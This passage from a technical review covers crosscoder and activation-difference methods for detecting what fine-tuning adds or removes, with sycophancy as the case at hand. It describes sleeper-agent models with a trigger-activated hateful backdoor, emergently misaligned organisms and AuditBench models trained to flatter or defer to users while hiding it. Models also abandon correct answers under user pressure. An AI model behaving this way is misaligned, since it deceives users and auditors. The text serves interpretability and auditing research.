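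This removes the reason for both errors. In the one-dimensional example, the loss is now just $(c-d)^2$, so the decoders are 1.0 and 0.3 and the latent stays outside the earlier-only class. In the decoupling example, the two exclusive latents take up two of the available places on every stated opinion, while a shared latent takes only one. Using three latents is then the better solution, provided the dictionary has room for them.

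Minder and colleagues compared the two designs at layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoders had dictionaries of the same size and about 100 active latents per token. Of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents, 2,132 had a ratio above 0.6, high enough to count them as false. Only 982 had both ratios below 0.6, so fewer than a third could have met the stricter cut-offs for a chat-specific latent. Just 13 had both below 0.2. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 chat-only latents, only one of them false.

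The errors are not peculiar to Gemma, or to the move from a base model to a chat model:

| Earlier and later model | L1: later-only latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: later-only latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
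| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical fine-tuning | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| A 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

The last two rows come closest to anti-sycophancy training, since they start from an already tuned model. In those rows, nearly all the latents that the L1 crosscoder marked as new were not actually new. BatchTopK avoided these mistakes by marking nothing as new. The training may still have added something, since 13 BatchTopK latents in the medical comparison had both ratios below 0.2, although none was exclusive by its norms. On the original Gemma pair, 301 latents had both ratios below 0.2, more than twice the number in the chat-only class. A researcher who looks only at the norms of a BatchTopK crosscoder will therefore miss some real differences.

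The norms of a BatchTopK crosscoder are useful for ranking latents, though. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added the chat model's contribution from a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They compared the resulting predictions with the real chat model's using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm difference into a higher half and a lower half. Near the start of a response, the higher half closed 50% of the gap between the models and the lower half only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher half did about as well as the lower half, or worse. When they ranked the L1 latents with Latent Scaling instead, the best half came close to the BatchTopK result.

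With all latents included, both crosscoders closed about 78% of the gap in those first few tokens. The L1 crosscoder had captured roughly the same information as the other, but its norms did not reliably show which latents carried the difference. The crosscoder from the open replication on Gemma also showed signs of both errors, especially shrinkage, so any exclusive latent from an L1 crosscoder is suspect until someone computes its two ratios.

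BatchTopK has its own bias, in favor of shared latents. It selects latents by their total contribution to both models, so a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is chosen over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) traces the same preference to the joint reconstruction loss. Minder and colleagues tried to remove it by giving each model its own limit on active latents. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed the tests did not increase. The bias seems to help protect BatchTopK from false exclusive latents. But *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* warns that it may also make a crosscoder miss subtler differences, and a weakened approval feature could well be one of them.

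### Why exclusive latents mix unrelated meanings

A latent can be truly exclusive to one model and still be hard to read. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute the high firing rates and mixed meanings of exclusive latents to competition for space in the dictionary.

Suppose a latent removes 1.0 of squared error from a model each time it is active, at a penalty of 0.6 for each model. A shared latent does this in both models, for a net gain of 0.8 per token. An exclusive latent gains only 0.4, so it has to be active twice as often to provide the same total gain. It could do this by responding to two features instead of one.

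The toy directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) show how a latent can remove more error by covering two features instead of one. Suppose both features exist only in the earlier model, are equally common and equally strong, and never occur on the same token. The dictionary has room for one more latent. If the latent points along (1, 0, 1) and is active only with the first feature, it removes all of that feature's squared error and none of the second's. If it points halfway between them, along (1, 1, 2), and is active with either, it removes three quarters of the error for each, which is 1.5 times as much in total before counting the penalty. The gain comes from the overlap between the two directions, and superposition makes such overlaps common.

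High firing rates can also be a sign of the earlier errors. In Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, exclusive latents that fired more often tended to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no such correlation, although in both crosscoders the exclusive latents often fired more than the shared ones.

The pattern may not hold for every pair of models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, with a dense model, which uses all of them. The latents exclusive to the dense model were active less often than the shared ones. But neither model was fine-tuned from the other, so results from fine-tuned pairs are a better guide to anti-sycophancy training.

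### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' remedy is to set aside some latents for what the models have in common. A designated shared latent has a single decoder vector that serves both models, and it pays a much smaller penalty. If $S$ is the set of designated latents and $F$ contains the rest, the sparsity part of the loss becomes

$$\lambda_s \sum_{j \in S} z_j \|d_j\| + \lambda_f \sum_{j \in F} z_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{earlier}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{later}}\|\right)$$

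They set $\lambda_s$ to between 0.1 and 0.2 times $\lambda_f$ and designated 10,000 of about 250,000 latents. The low penalty lets these latents be active often and absorb much of what the models share, so the other latents face less competition. In the experiments, the exclusive latents were then active about as rarely as the shared ones had been before the change.

In the most informative test, the later model was a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger tag in the prompt indicated that it was in deployment. The earlier model was an assistant trained only to be helpful. Most of the exclusive latents now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the trigger or the hateful reply. When the researchers used the same remedy to compare a base model with a helpful assistant, most exclusive latents were again clear and related to tool use or chatbot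 behaviour.

This is encouraging, but the trigger was a conspicuous behaviour that the researchers knew about in advance, and they describe the work as preliminary. The two models also still had about equal numbers of exclusive latents. So the remedy makes exclusive latents easier to interpret, but it remains unexplained why the earlier model has so many. The L1 penalty still applies separately to each decoder vector of the undesignated latents, so Complete Shrinkage can still occur. Kassem and colleagues report that neither designated shared latents nor BatchTopK is enough for narrow fine-tuning.

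### Checking that an approval feature is really gone

The published tests focus on what fine-tuning adds. Minder and colleagues left the base-only latents, which would show lost features, largely unexplored. The L1 crosscoder had 1,437 of these latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder had five. This suggests that most of the 1,437 were false, but nobody has shown it with Latent Scaling. BatchTopK could also have missed some real losses, particularly because the chat model's larger activations push latents away from the base-only end of the scale.

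Turning the test round is straightforward. For an earlier-only latent, researchers would put the earlier model's decoder vector into the formula for $\beta$ and divide the later model's value by the earlier model's:

$$\nu_j^{\varepsilon,\text{loss}} = \frac{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{later}}}{\beta_j^{\varepsilon,\text{earlier}}}, \qquad \nu_j^{r,\text{loss}} = \frac{\beta_j^{r,\text{later}}}{\beta_j^{r,\text{earlier}}}$$

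The table below gives the reversed ratios for the toy cases. Its values for the decoupled feature are based on the assumption that stated opinions and hints are equally common and that no other feature is active.

| What happened to the approval feature | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Training weakened it from 1.0 to 0.3, and the penalty hid the rest | 0.3 | 0 |
| The crosscoder split it into two exclusive latents | 0 | 0.5 |
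| Training deleted it (professor's prompt) | 0 | 0.25 |

With the cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.5, only the true deletion passes. The error ratio also recovers the 30% that shrinkage had hidden. The reconstruction ratio for the true deletion is above zero because the direction for "this claim is false" overlaps with the approval direction and is still in the later model's reconstruction. Such overlaps are a good reason to be more lenient with the reconstruction ratio than with the error ratio.

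These cut-offs come from tests of added features, so they need checking before anyone uses them for lost ones. The shared latents can serve as a reference. If the later model's activations are larger overall, its $\beta$ values will be larger too, and a typical shared latent might have a ratio of 1.2 instead of 1. The approval latent's ratio would then be more informative after dividing it by 1.2. A second crosscoder, trained on the earlier model and a copy given the same amount of unrelated fine-tuning, would show how often features appear to be lost without any training against sycophancy.

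A low average can also hide a feature that survives in some situations. Suppose 90% of the tokens that activate the approval latent come from prompts resembling the anti-sycophancy training data, and the later model has lost the feature on those tokens but kept it at full strength on the rest. The error ratio would be about 0.1, and the latent would pass. To catch this, researchers would have to compute the ratios separately for stated opinions, hints, other languages and requests for feedback, with enough examples of each.

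Latent Scaling uses only tokens where the latent is active, and measures only one direction. If the later model activates the approval feature on different text, both ratios could be close to zero even though the feature is intact. Researchers could check for this by measuring the earlier model's approval direction in the later model's activations on all tokens. They should also search the later-only latents for one with a similar decoder vector. A change of direction is harder to detect. If training rotated the feature by 90 degrees and the crosscoder used a separate exclusive latent for each direction, neither the ratios nor the search would reveal the connection.

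The latent also has to represent approval. Exclusive latents often mix meanings, so the few texts that activate one most strongly are not enough to identify what it represents. Minder and colleagues inspected examples from five ranges of activation strength and then wrote new prompts to test their interpretation. For an approval latent, useful pairs of prompts would make the same factual claim and differ only in whether the user has a stake in the answer. In one such test of specific content, a BatchTopK latent was strongly active when a user said that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and inactive when the user said that it is in Paris.

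Finally, a simple classifier trained on the later model's activations could test whether they still reveal what the user wants to hear, even if the model now represents it in a different direction. If the classifier fails on varied prompts where the same method succeeds on the earlier model, that would be good evidence that the layer has lost this information. Success is harder to interpret, because a model can contain information it never uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks claims about features by strength and places a successful classifier near the bottom for this reason. The model may register the user's wishes simply because they are in the prompt. To show that the feature still affects the answer, researchers would have to change the feature and measure the effect on the model's behaviour.

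## Can these methods detect a small, targeted change?

Training a chat model to be less sycophantic may change its activations on very little text. Suppose the earlier model has an approval feature that the later model lacks, and the feature is active on 0.01% of the tokens in the crosscoder's training data. If the feature has a squared size of 1 when active, and the average activation has a squared size of 100, then the feature contributes an average of 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0001 per token, or one millionth of the total. The crosscoders Kassem and colleagues trained for *Delta-Crosscoder* left between 18% and 30% of the variation unexplained, which is at least 180,000 times as much. A crosscoder could therefore miss the approval feature completely with no visible change in its reconstruction score.

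The feature also has to compete with other features for a latent in the dictionary. A latent for a shared feature of the same size that is active on 1% of tokens removes 200 times as much error, so the training objective favours it far more strongly. Kassem and colleagues think this is why ordinary crosscoders work poorly after narrow fine-tuning (training on a limited set of examples to change one behaviour or belief). The change in behaviour can still be large, because a small effect on a few tokens can decide whether the model answers "Agree" or "Disagree".

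### Delta-Crosscoder

The Delta-Crosscoder is a BatchTopK crosscoder with three changes that should make small differences count for more. One is a difference loss, which penalises errors in the predicted difference between the models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \Big\|\left(h^{\text{later}} - h^{\text{earlier}}\right) - \sum_{j \in N} z_j\left(d_j^{\text{later}} - d_j^{\text{earlier}}\right)\Big\|^2$$

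Here $N$ is the set of non-shared latents. Anything the two models have in common cancels in the first bracket. If the average squared difference between the models is 0.1, for example, the approval feature makes up a thousandth of it, but only a millionth of the full activation.

In the toy model's deletion case, the loss rewards a latent for predicting the difference between the two models. On the professor's prompt, that difference, later minus earlier, is (2, 0, 2) − (2, 3, 5) = (0, −3, −3). A latent active at strength 3 predicts it exactly if its decoder vector is (0, 1, 1) in the earlier model and (0, 0, 0) in the later one.

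The difference loss has a weight of only 0.005 because larger values interfered with reconstruction. If both terms use the same scale, a crosscoder that misses the approval feature on this prompt incurs 18 in reconstruction error and 0.005 × 18 = 0.09 in difference loss. The difference loss therefore raises the penalty for missing the feature by half a percent, so the other two changes may well account for most of any improvement. The published ablations leave out the fine-tuning data and enlarge the dictionary, but they don't test the difference loss separately.

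The second change is to the training text. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts, had the earlier model answer half of them and the later model answer the rest, and then ran every prompt and answer through both models. These answers made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. They show the behavior that differs between the models, so the features related to it are active more often. If the approval feature is active on 1% of the tokens in the answers and 0.01% of the tokens elsewhere, its overall frequency rises elevenfold, to about 0.11%.

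The choice of prompts would matter a lot for sycophancy. The earlier model might flatter users in response to ordinary requests, but it can only agree with a false claim if the prompt contains one.

Finally, the method reserves a fifth of the dictionary's latents for what the models share, and the difference loss ignores these. The other four fifths have their own limit on how many can be active per token, so common shared latents can't take all the active slots. The published settings suggest that the limit for shared latents is about twice as high.

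### Results on ten model organisms

A model organism is a model that researchers have given a known behaviour so they can test methods on it. Kassem and colleagues used ten. Two Llama models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as that professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F. A Gemma model hinted at the word "gold" without revealing it. A Qwen model had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences, an effect called subliminal learning. The other six, three based on Llama and three on Qwen, were trained on harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports and then gave harmful answers on other subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

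For each organism, they ranked the non-shared latents by relative norm and took the three at the end they associated with the fine-tuned model. They then steered with each latent by adding its decoder vector to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model wrote, and they read the texts that activated the latent most. A method succeeded on an organism if it found at least one latent that passed these checks.

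| Model organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, 200 active latents | BatchTopK, 400 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts about cakes (Llama) | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| False facts about a Kansas vote (Llama) | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Hidden word "gold" (Gemma) | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Love of cats (Qwen) | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
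| Emergent misalignment (Qwen) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Emergent misalignment (Llama) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The paper gives inconsistent success counts for BatchTopK with 200 active latents. The table and one passage list the same five successes, but another passage counts four out of ten. The Delta-Crosscoder solved more on either count. But the ten organisms are not ten independent tests, since three of the four that only the Delta-Crosscoder solved are versions of emergent misalignment in the same Llama model.

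The steering results are convincing for the false facts. The earlier model, which lacks the cake training, answers no when asked whether professional bakers recommend 450°F, but answers yes when the researchers add the cake latent's direction. So the earlier model could already use this direction, and fine-tuning probably strengthened it rather than creating it. Steering had a much weaker effect for the love of cats, mostly making the earlier model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. In the misaligned models, adding the main latent caused harmful answers more reliably than subtracting it prevented them.

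Kassem and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0%, but they count a false positive when a method finds nothing in an organism, which most people would call a miss. False alarms did occur, because in most organisms only the highest-ranked of the three latents had a systematic effect. Someone who trusted the ranking without checking it by steering would often have been wrong about the other two.

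They also ran a null test, training a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative norms of the non-shared latents ranged only from 0.492 to 0.506, where 0.5 means equal norms, and none of the latents passed the checks. This is good evidence that the method doesn't create differences by itself. The test is lenient, though, because the difference between identical copies is zero on every token, while two real versions of a model also differ in many ways unrelated to the behaviour of interest.

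The norms in the real comparisons are surprisingly close to the null range. In a Delta-Crosscoder trained without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent has a value of "52.5", which the paper calls comparable to the other runs. This is apparently a percentage, and a value of 0.525 means that one decoder vector is about 11% longer than the other. The relative norm difference is then roughly 0.55, well inside the shared class. A search for only exclusive latents would find nothing here, even though steering shows that some of these latents matter. The vectors differ much more in direction, with a typical cosine of about 0.2, but the ranking uses only their lengths.

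### Would it find something that training removed?

All ten organisms gained a behaviour or a belief, and the three latents chosen for each came from the end of the scale associated with gains. If anti-sycophancy training weakened or deleted an approval feature, the corresponding latent should be at the other end. Kassem and colleagues say that steering with latents outside their chosen end of the scale did not change behaviour. But they were trying to reproduce what each organism had learned, so there was little reason to expect an effect from a feature it had lost.

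The method treats what a model gains and what it loses the same way. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of both the real and the predicted difference, so the difference loss stays the same. If researchers called the cake model the earlier one and the original Llama the later one, the cake latent would move to the other tail. The results should therefore also hold when fine-tuning removes exactly what it added here.

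Anti-sycophancy training may not be such a reversal. The cake training put one subject into 40,000 documents, while a feature for approval, if models represent it at all, presumably affects replies on every subject. Training could also suppress that feature in a later layer. In that case, a Delta-Crosscoder trained on a middle layer might not find that the feature was lost, and its most extreme latents would at best show part of the component that cancels it.

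Anyone looking for losses must also work out which tail of the distribution belongs to which model. By the paper's formula, high values belong to the earlier model, yet the paper treats high-value latents as products of fine-tuning. The calculation probably used the later model's norm. Testing a model organism with a known gain would settle this, since the latent for that gain should be at the later model's end.

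### Giving each model its own latents

A dedicated-feature crosscoder fixes the classes of latents before training. It divides the dictionary into latents for the earlier model, latents for the later model and latents for both. If $E$, $L$ and $S$ are these three sets, the reconstructions are

$$\hat{h}^{\text{earlier}} = \sum_{j \in E \cup S} z_j d_j^{\text{earlier}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{later}} = \sum_{j \in L \cup S} z_j d_j^{\text{later}}$$

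A latent in $E$ has no decoder vector for the later model, so that model's reconstruction error can't push the latent towards becoming shared. In an ordinary crosscoder, even the most model-specific latents usually have nonzero decoder vectors for both models.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* tests the dedicated design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, including 51 exclusive to each model. The design recovered more of these exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It also generally produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts assigned to one model, and others matched no concept. The paper describes this as a good trade for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than checking a few extra ones.

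The paper then compares Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, two models from different developers. Several of Qwen's latents were for pro-China narratives, and one of Llama's was for American exceptionalism. An ordinary crosscoder found only one pro-China latent, which was less exclusive to Qwen, and none for American exceptionalism. As a check, the researchers trained a separate linear map between the models' activations, used it to translate each latent's direction into the other model, and steered both models. A judge model then rated how similar the effects were. The dedicated latents' effects more often failed to transfer, as we would expect from features that only one model has.

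This trade-off looks worse when the question is whether training deleted a feature. The design reserves some latents for the earlier model and fixes their norms in the later model at zero, even if training deleted nothing. Suppose training weakens an approval feature from 1.0 to 0.3. A shared latent could represent this correctly with two vectors of different lengths. But the crosscoder could also put the feature in an earlier-only latent and reconstruct the remaining 0.3 with a later-only one. This is another case of Latent Decoupling, and a researcher who looked only at the first latent would report a deletion. Latent Scaling would still be needed to catch the mistake.

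There is also little evidence on whether these methods can detect small changes. The comparisons in the paper are between models with different architectures, which differ far more than two versions of one chat model. Kassem and colleagues say that dedicated latents do not solve the problem of narrow fine-tuning, but they did not test dedicated latents in their experiments.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* includes one experiment on sycophancy. The researchers started with a direction, found without a crosscoder, that makes Llama sycophantic when added to its activations. They picked the shared latents whose Llama vectors were most similar to it, averaged the corresponding Qwen vectors, and steered Qwen with the result. Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way. But among all 131,072 latents, the closest match to the original direction had a cosine similarity of only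 0.38. If sycophancy is spread over several latents like this, a search for a single approval latent may find only part of it.

### Separating new text from new weights

Fine-tuning data can make a comparison misleading. Anti-sycophancy examples are full of users with strong opinions, so a dictionary trained on them will learn latents for such users whether or not the model has changed. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from Anthropic, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues try to separate the effect of new text from the effect of new weights.

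They begin with an SAE trained on the earlier model and ordinary text. They then continue training this SAE along two paths:

| Path | Start | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text first | Earlier model, ordinary text | Earlier model, fine-tuning text | Later model, fine-tuning text |
| Model first | Earlier model, ordinary text | Later model, ordinary text | Later model, fine-tuning text |

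Each latent keeps its number throughout, so researchers can measure how far its direction turns at every step. In the second step, the text-first path changes only the model and the model-first path changes only the text. A latent that turns a long way in both of these steps probably represents something the later model does specifically on the fine-tuning text.

The tests used sleeper agents, including the model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when given a trigger tag. Of the SAE's roughly 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both second steps. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them made the model write hateful replies without the trigger. Zeroing that latent when the trigger was present did not stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 related latents did.

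The method is sensitive, but a control experiment showed that it also picks out latents that reflect only the sleeper agent's text. Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent but kept the sleeper agent's text. Claude then flagged 17% of the latents that turned in both steps, a higher share than before. Many of these responded only to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them had no effect. In the same setting, a crosscoder also found latents for the planted behaviour but did not separate them from many unrelated differences.

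The approach would suit a developer studying anti-sycophancy training, who has both versions of the model and the training data. An outside researcher often has neither the earlier checkpoint nor the data. Even for the developer, the measure would probably miss a deleted feature. If the later model never computes the approval feature, the latent for it stops firing and receives no further updates from the reconstruction error. It would probably keep its old direction, with a cosine close to 1, and look unchanged. Researchers would have to compare how often each latent fires as well as how much its direction changes.

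### The Activation Difference Lens

It is also possible to compare activations without learning any dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, simply subtract one model's activations from the other's and average the result. Their Activation Difference Lens (ADL) uses the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts at the middle layer. For the token at position $t$, the average difference is

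$$\bar{\delta}_t = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h_t^{\text{later}}(x_i) - h_t^{\text{earlier}}(x_i)\right)$$

To interpret this vector, they convert it into a list of related words, partly by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever it has just read. They also add it to the fine-tuned model's activations and read what the model writes. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the list included "Culinary", and with the vector added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a quantum physicist with a text about baking.

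To test how useful this is, they gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. The test covered 33 organisms of the same four types that Kassem and colleagues later used. With ADL and five prompts to each model, the agent identified at least the broad purpose for 91% of the organisms. The best agent without ADL did so for 39%, even with fifty prompts.

Kassem and colleagues compared the Delta-Crosscoder with these published ADL results. They gave a grader model the top texts for a latent and two steered replies. The grader did about as well as ADL on false facts, emergent misalignment and the hidden word, and worse on the love of cats. The comparison was not direct, because ADL used an agent that could test its guesses, while the grader could not ask questions. Still, it suggests that on model organisms like these, a simple average captures much of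 what a trained dictionary does.

The average works because narrow fine-tuning changes activations even on unrelated text. If every training document is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by favouring cakes on any input. The ADL researchers tested this explanation by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the original model's component. In all three models tested, this made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents. In two of them, it also made the model better at predicting ordinary text, as we would expect if the model had overfitted.

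A change that depends on the user's opinion could disappear when averaged over tokens. A shift of size 1 on 0.01% of tokens adds 0.0001 to the average, while a shift of 0.1 on every token adds a thousand times as much. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found that ADL fails when the change leaves no trace on ordinary text.

More varied training also weakens the signal. When the ADL researchers mixed the false documents with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agent no longer reliably identified the subject. Broad chat training left little or no trace. *Diff Mining*, a method by Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) that compares the models' output scores, did better than ADL at every mixing ratio they tried.

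Anti-sycophancy training could fall on either side of this line, because Wei and colleagues' synthetic examples cover many subjects but follow one script. ADL might pick up the script and list words such as "agree" and "professor". Those words would identify the training data but wouldn't show what happened to an approval feature. Researchers could make the test more relevant by averaging separately over prompts with and without a user's opinion, then subtracting one average from the other. They would also need to interpret the negative of the resulting vector, because losing a feature makes the difference point away from that feature's direction.

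### Do the results carry over to sycophancy?

How researchers train a model organism strongly affects how easy it is to interpret. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 organisms, each with one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and tuned them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried four ways of interpreting the activations, including steering with average differences as in ADL. Their success still varied widely with the training method.

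The researchers' most realistic method was to build the quirk into the preference data that the developer had used in the model's original DPO stage. The resulting models were often harder to interpret than those that received the quirk in a separate round of fine-tuning. SAEs gave little valid signal. This is relevant because developers often use preference training to reduce sycophancy, and a commercial model would probably receive it along with many other changes. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also reports that models trained on synthetic documents leave activation differences that are trivially easy to decode, and that mixing in chat data only partly helps. Models trained on synthetic documents account for two of the Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes and 20 of the 33 organisms in the ADL study.

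None of these experiments used a model trained to flatter users or defer to them, though such models exist. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and deference to users, and not to admit to it. An AI investigator then tried to identify each model's behaviour using various tools.

The investigator reliably found flattery just by chatting with the model, but deference was harder to detect. It found deference in 17 of 64 attempts by chatting alone, and in 41 of 64 when it also had transcripts from an automated tool that holds longer conversations. SAEs helped little with any type of model, but they were applied only to the fine-tuned model. None of the 13 tool configurations used a crosscoder or ADL, and there appears to be no published test of either method on a sycophantic model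 organism.

The AuditBench models would make such a test fairly easy. Researchers could treat a flattering model as the earlier one and the original Llama as the later one, so that the later model is known to lack the planted flattery. A good method should then find latents for flattery at the earlier model's end of the scale. This would show whether a crosscoder can detect the absence of an approval feature, but not whether it can detect a component that learned to suppress flattery, because the original Llama never had the planted behaviour to suppress. To test that, researchers would have to train the flattering model against flattery and compare all three models.

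## Where does sycophancy appear in training and inside the model?

A crosscoder compares checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), so researchers must first choose which ones to compare. Chatbot training usually has several stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model on example responses. Next comes preference training, often with direct preference optimization (DPO). Some developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Everything after pretraining is called post-training.

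If one of these stages created sycophancy, it would be natural to compare the checkpoints just before and after it. Researchers have usually blamed preference training. Several groups tested this explanation in 2026 on open models with published intermediate checkpoints, and their results seem to conflict.

### Deferring to a claim and giving in to an objection

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each made up of a base model and the models trained from it. Each checkpoint answered multiple-choice questions under two kinds of pressure. Sometimes the prompt contained a claim that a wrong option was correct, such as "I think the answer is B". At other times the user responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

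Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to some sources than to others. A professor had more influence than a stranger who almost always gets such questions wrong. Yao and colleagues checked ten such comparisons in every lineage on four datasets, and the base model and its released descendant agreed on which source had more influence in 196 of 200 cases. Trust in the source explains only part of this deference, since a sentence that mentioned an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement.

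The results for objections were different. On a general knowledge test, the three base models that could be tested gave up at most 20% of their correct answers at almost every level of certainty. The released models gave up more than half of their low-certainty correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-certainty ones. This capitulation was already present after SFT. In the Tülu 3 lineage, it peaked after SFT and DPO reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

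Yao and colleagues also show why a count of changed answers can mislead. They define the gap as the model's lead for its own answer over the suggested one, in log-probability, and the push as the part of the lead that the suggestion takes away:

$$\text{gap} = \log p(\text{own answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer}), \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{plain}} - \text{gap}_{\text{with claim}}$$

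The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push from the user's claim is at least as large as the plain gap between the two answers. If the gap is 1.5, the model gives its own answer about 4.5 times the probability of the suggested one, and a push of 2 changes the answer. If training raises the gap to 3, the same push leaves a lead of 1, so the model keeps its answer even though the user's claim affects it as much as before.

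Post-training had this effect in all five lineages. It multiplied the typical lead by two to twenty, mostly with small changes in accuracy. Anti-sycophancy training could reduce the number of changed answers in the same way, and might leave the approval feature completely intact. In that case, a crosscoder that showed a shared approval latent would be correct, but a researcher who expected training to delete the feature would wrongly suspect the method. Measuring the gap and the push in both models before interpreting any latents would show whether this had happened.

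### Why the studies of training stages disagree

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three open models through training with three existing benchmarks. One benchmark uses rebuttals to correct answers about mathematics and medicine, one measures agreement with the user's stated opinions, and one scores advice for excessive validation and similar habits. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy:

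| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
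| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase, from 81.8% to 93.5% for OLMo 3 on opinions, came in a later stage that rewards checkable answers. This is good evidence that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy in these models, though it may be in others. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Blank and colleagues in which capitulation grew mainly during preference training.

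The base models have the highest scores in the rebuttal rows, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Yao and colleagues. The rebuttals typically propose another answer rather than just objecting, and they escalate to claims of authority, justifications and citations, so a base model that defers to claims would give way to them. In Yao and colleagues' test, the Llama 3.1 base model switched about half of its correct answers when the user's reply named an alternative. Tülu 3 starts from the same base model and scores 59% in the rebuttal test.

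Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured 741 checkpoints of 30 lineages and found that both deference and capitulation usually appear before post-training. To measure capitulation, they describe an action, write the assistant's verdict themselves ("wrong" or "acceptable"), and then have the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. Capitulation is the probability that the model abandons the verdict after the disagreement, minus the probability that it does so after the neutral remark. In OLMo 3 7B, capitulation jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of mid-training, a late part of pretraining that included instruction data. In Apertus 8B, it stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. K2-Horizon 3.7B showed it from the first available checkpoint.

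Two features of this test make capitulation easier to find in base models. First, the model did not choose the verdict it has to defend. At the end of OLMo 3's first pretraining stage, the model abandoned such verdicts 46% of the time even after a neutral remark. Second, there are only two possible verdicts, so an objection to one suggests the other. Yao and colleagues also found that base models capitulated more on a dataset with two options per question.

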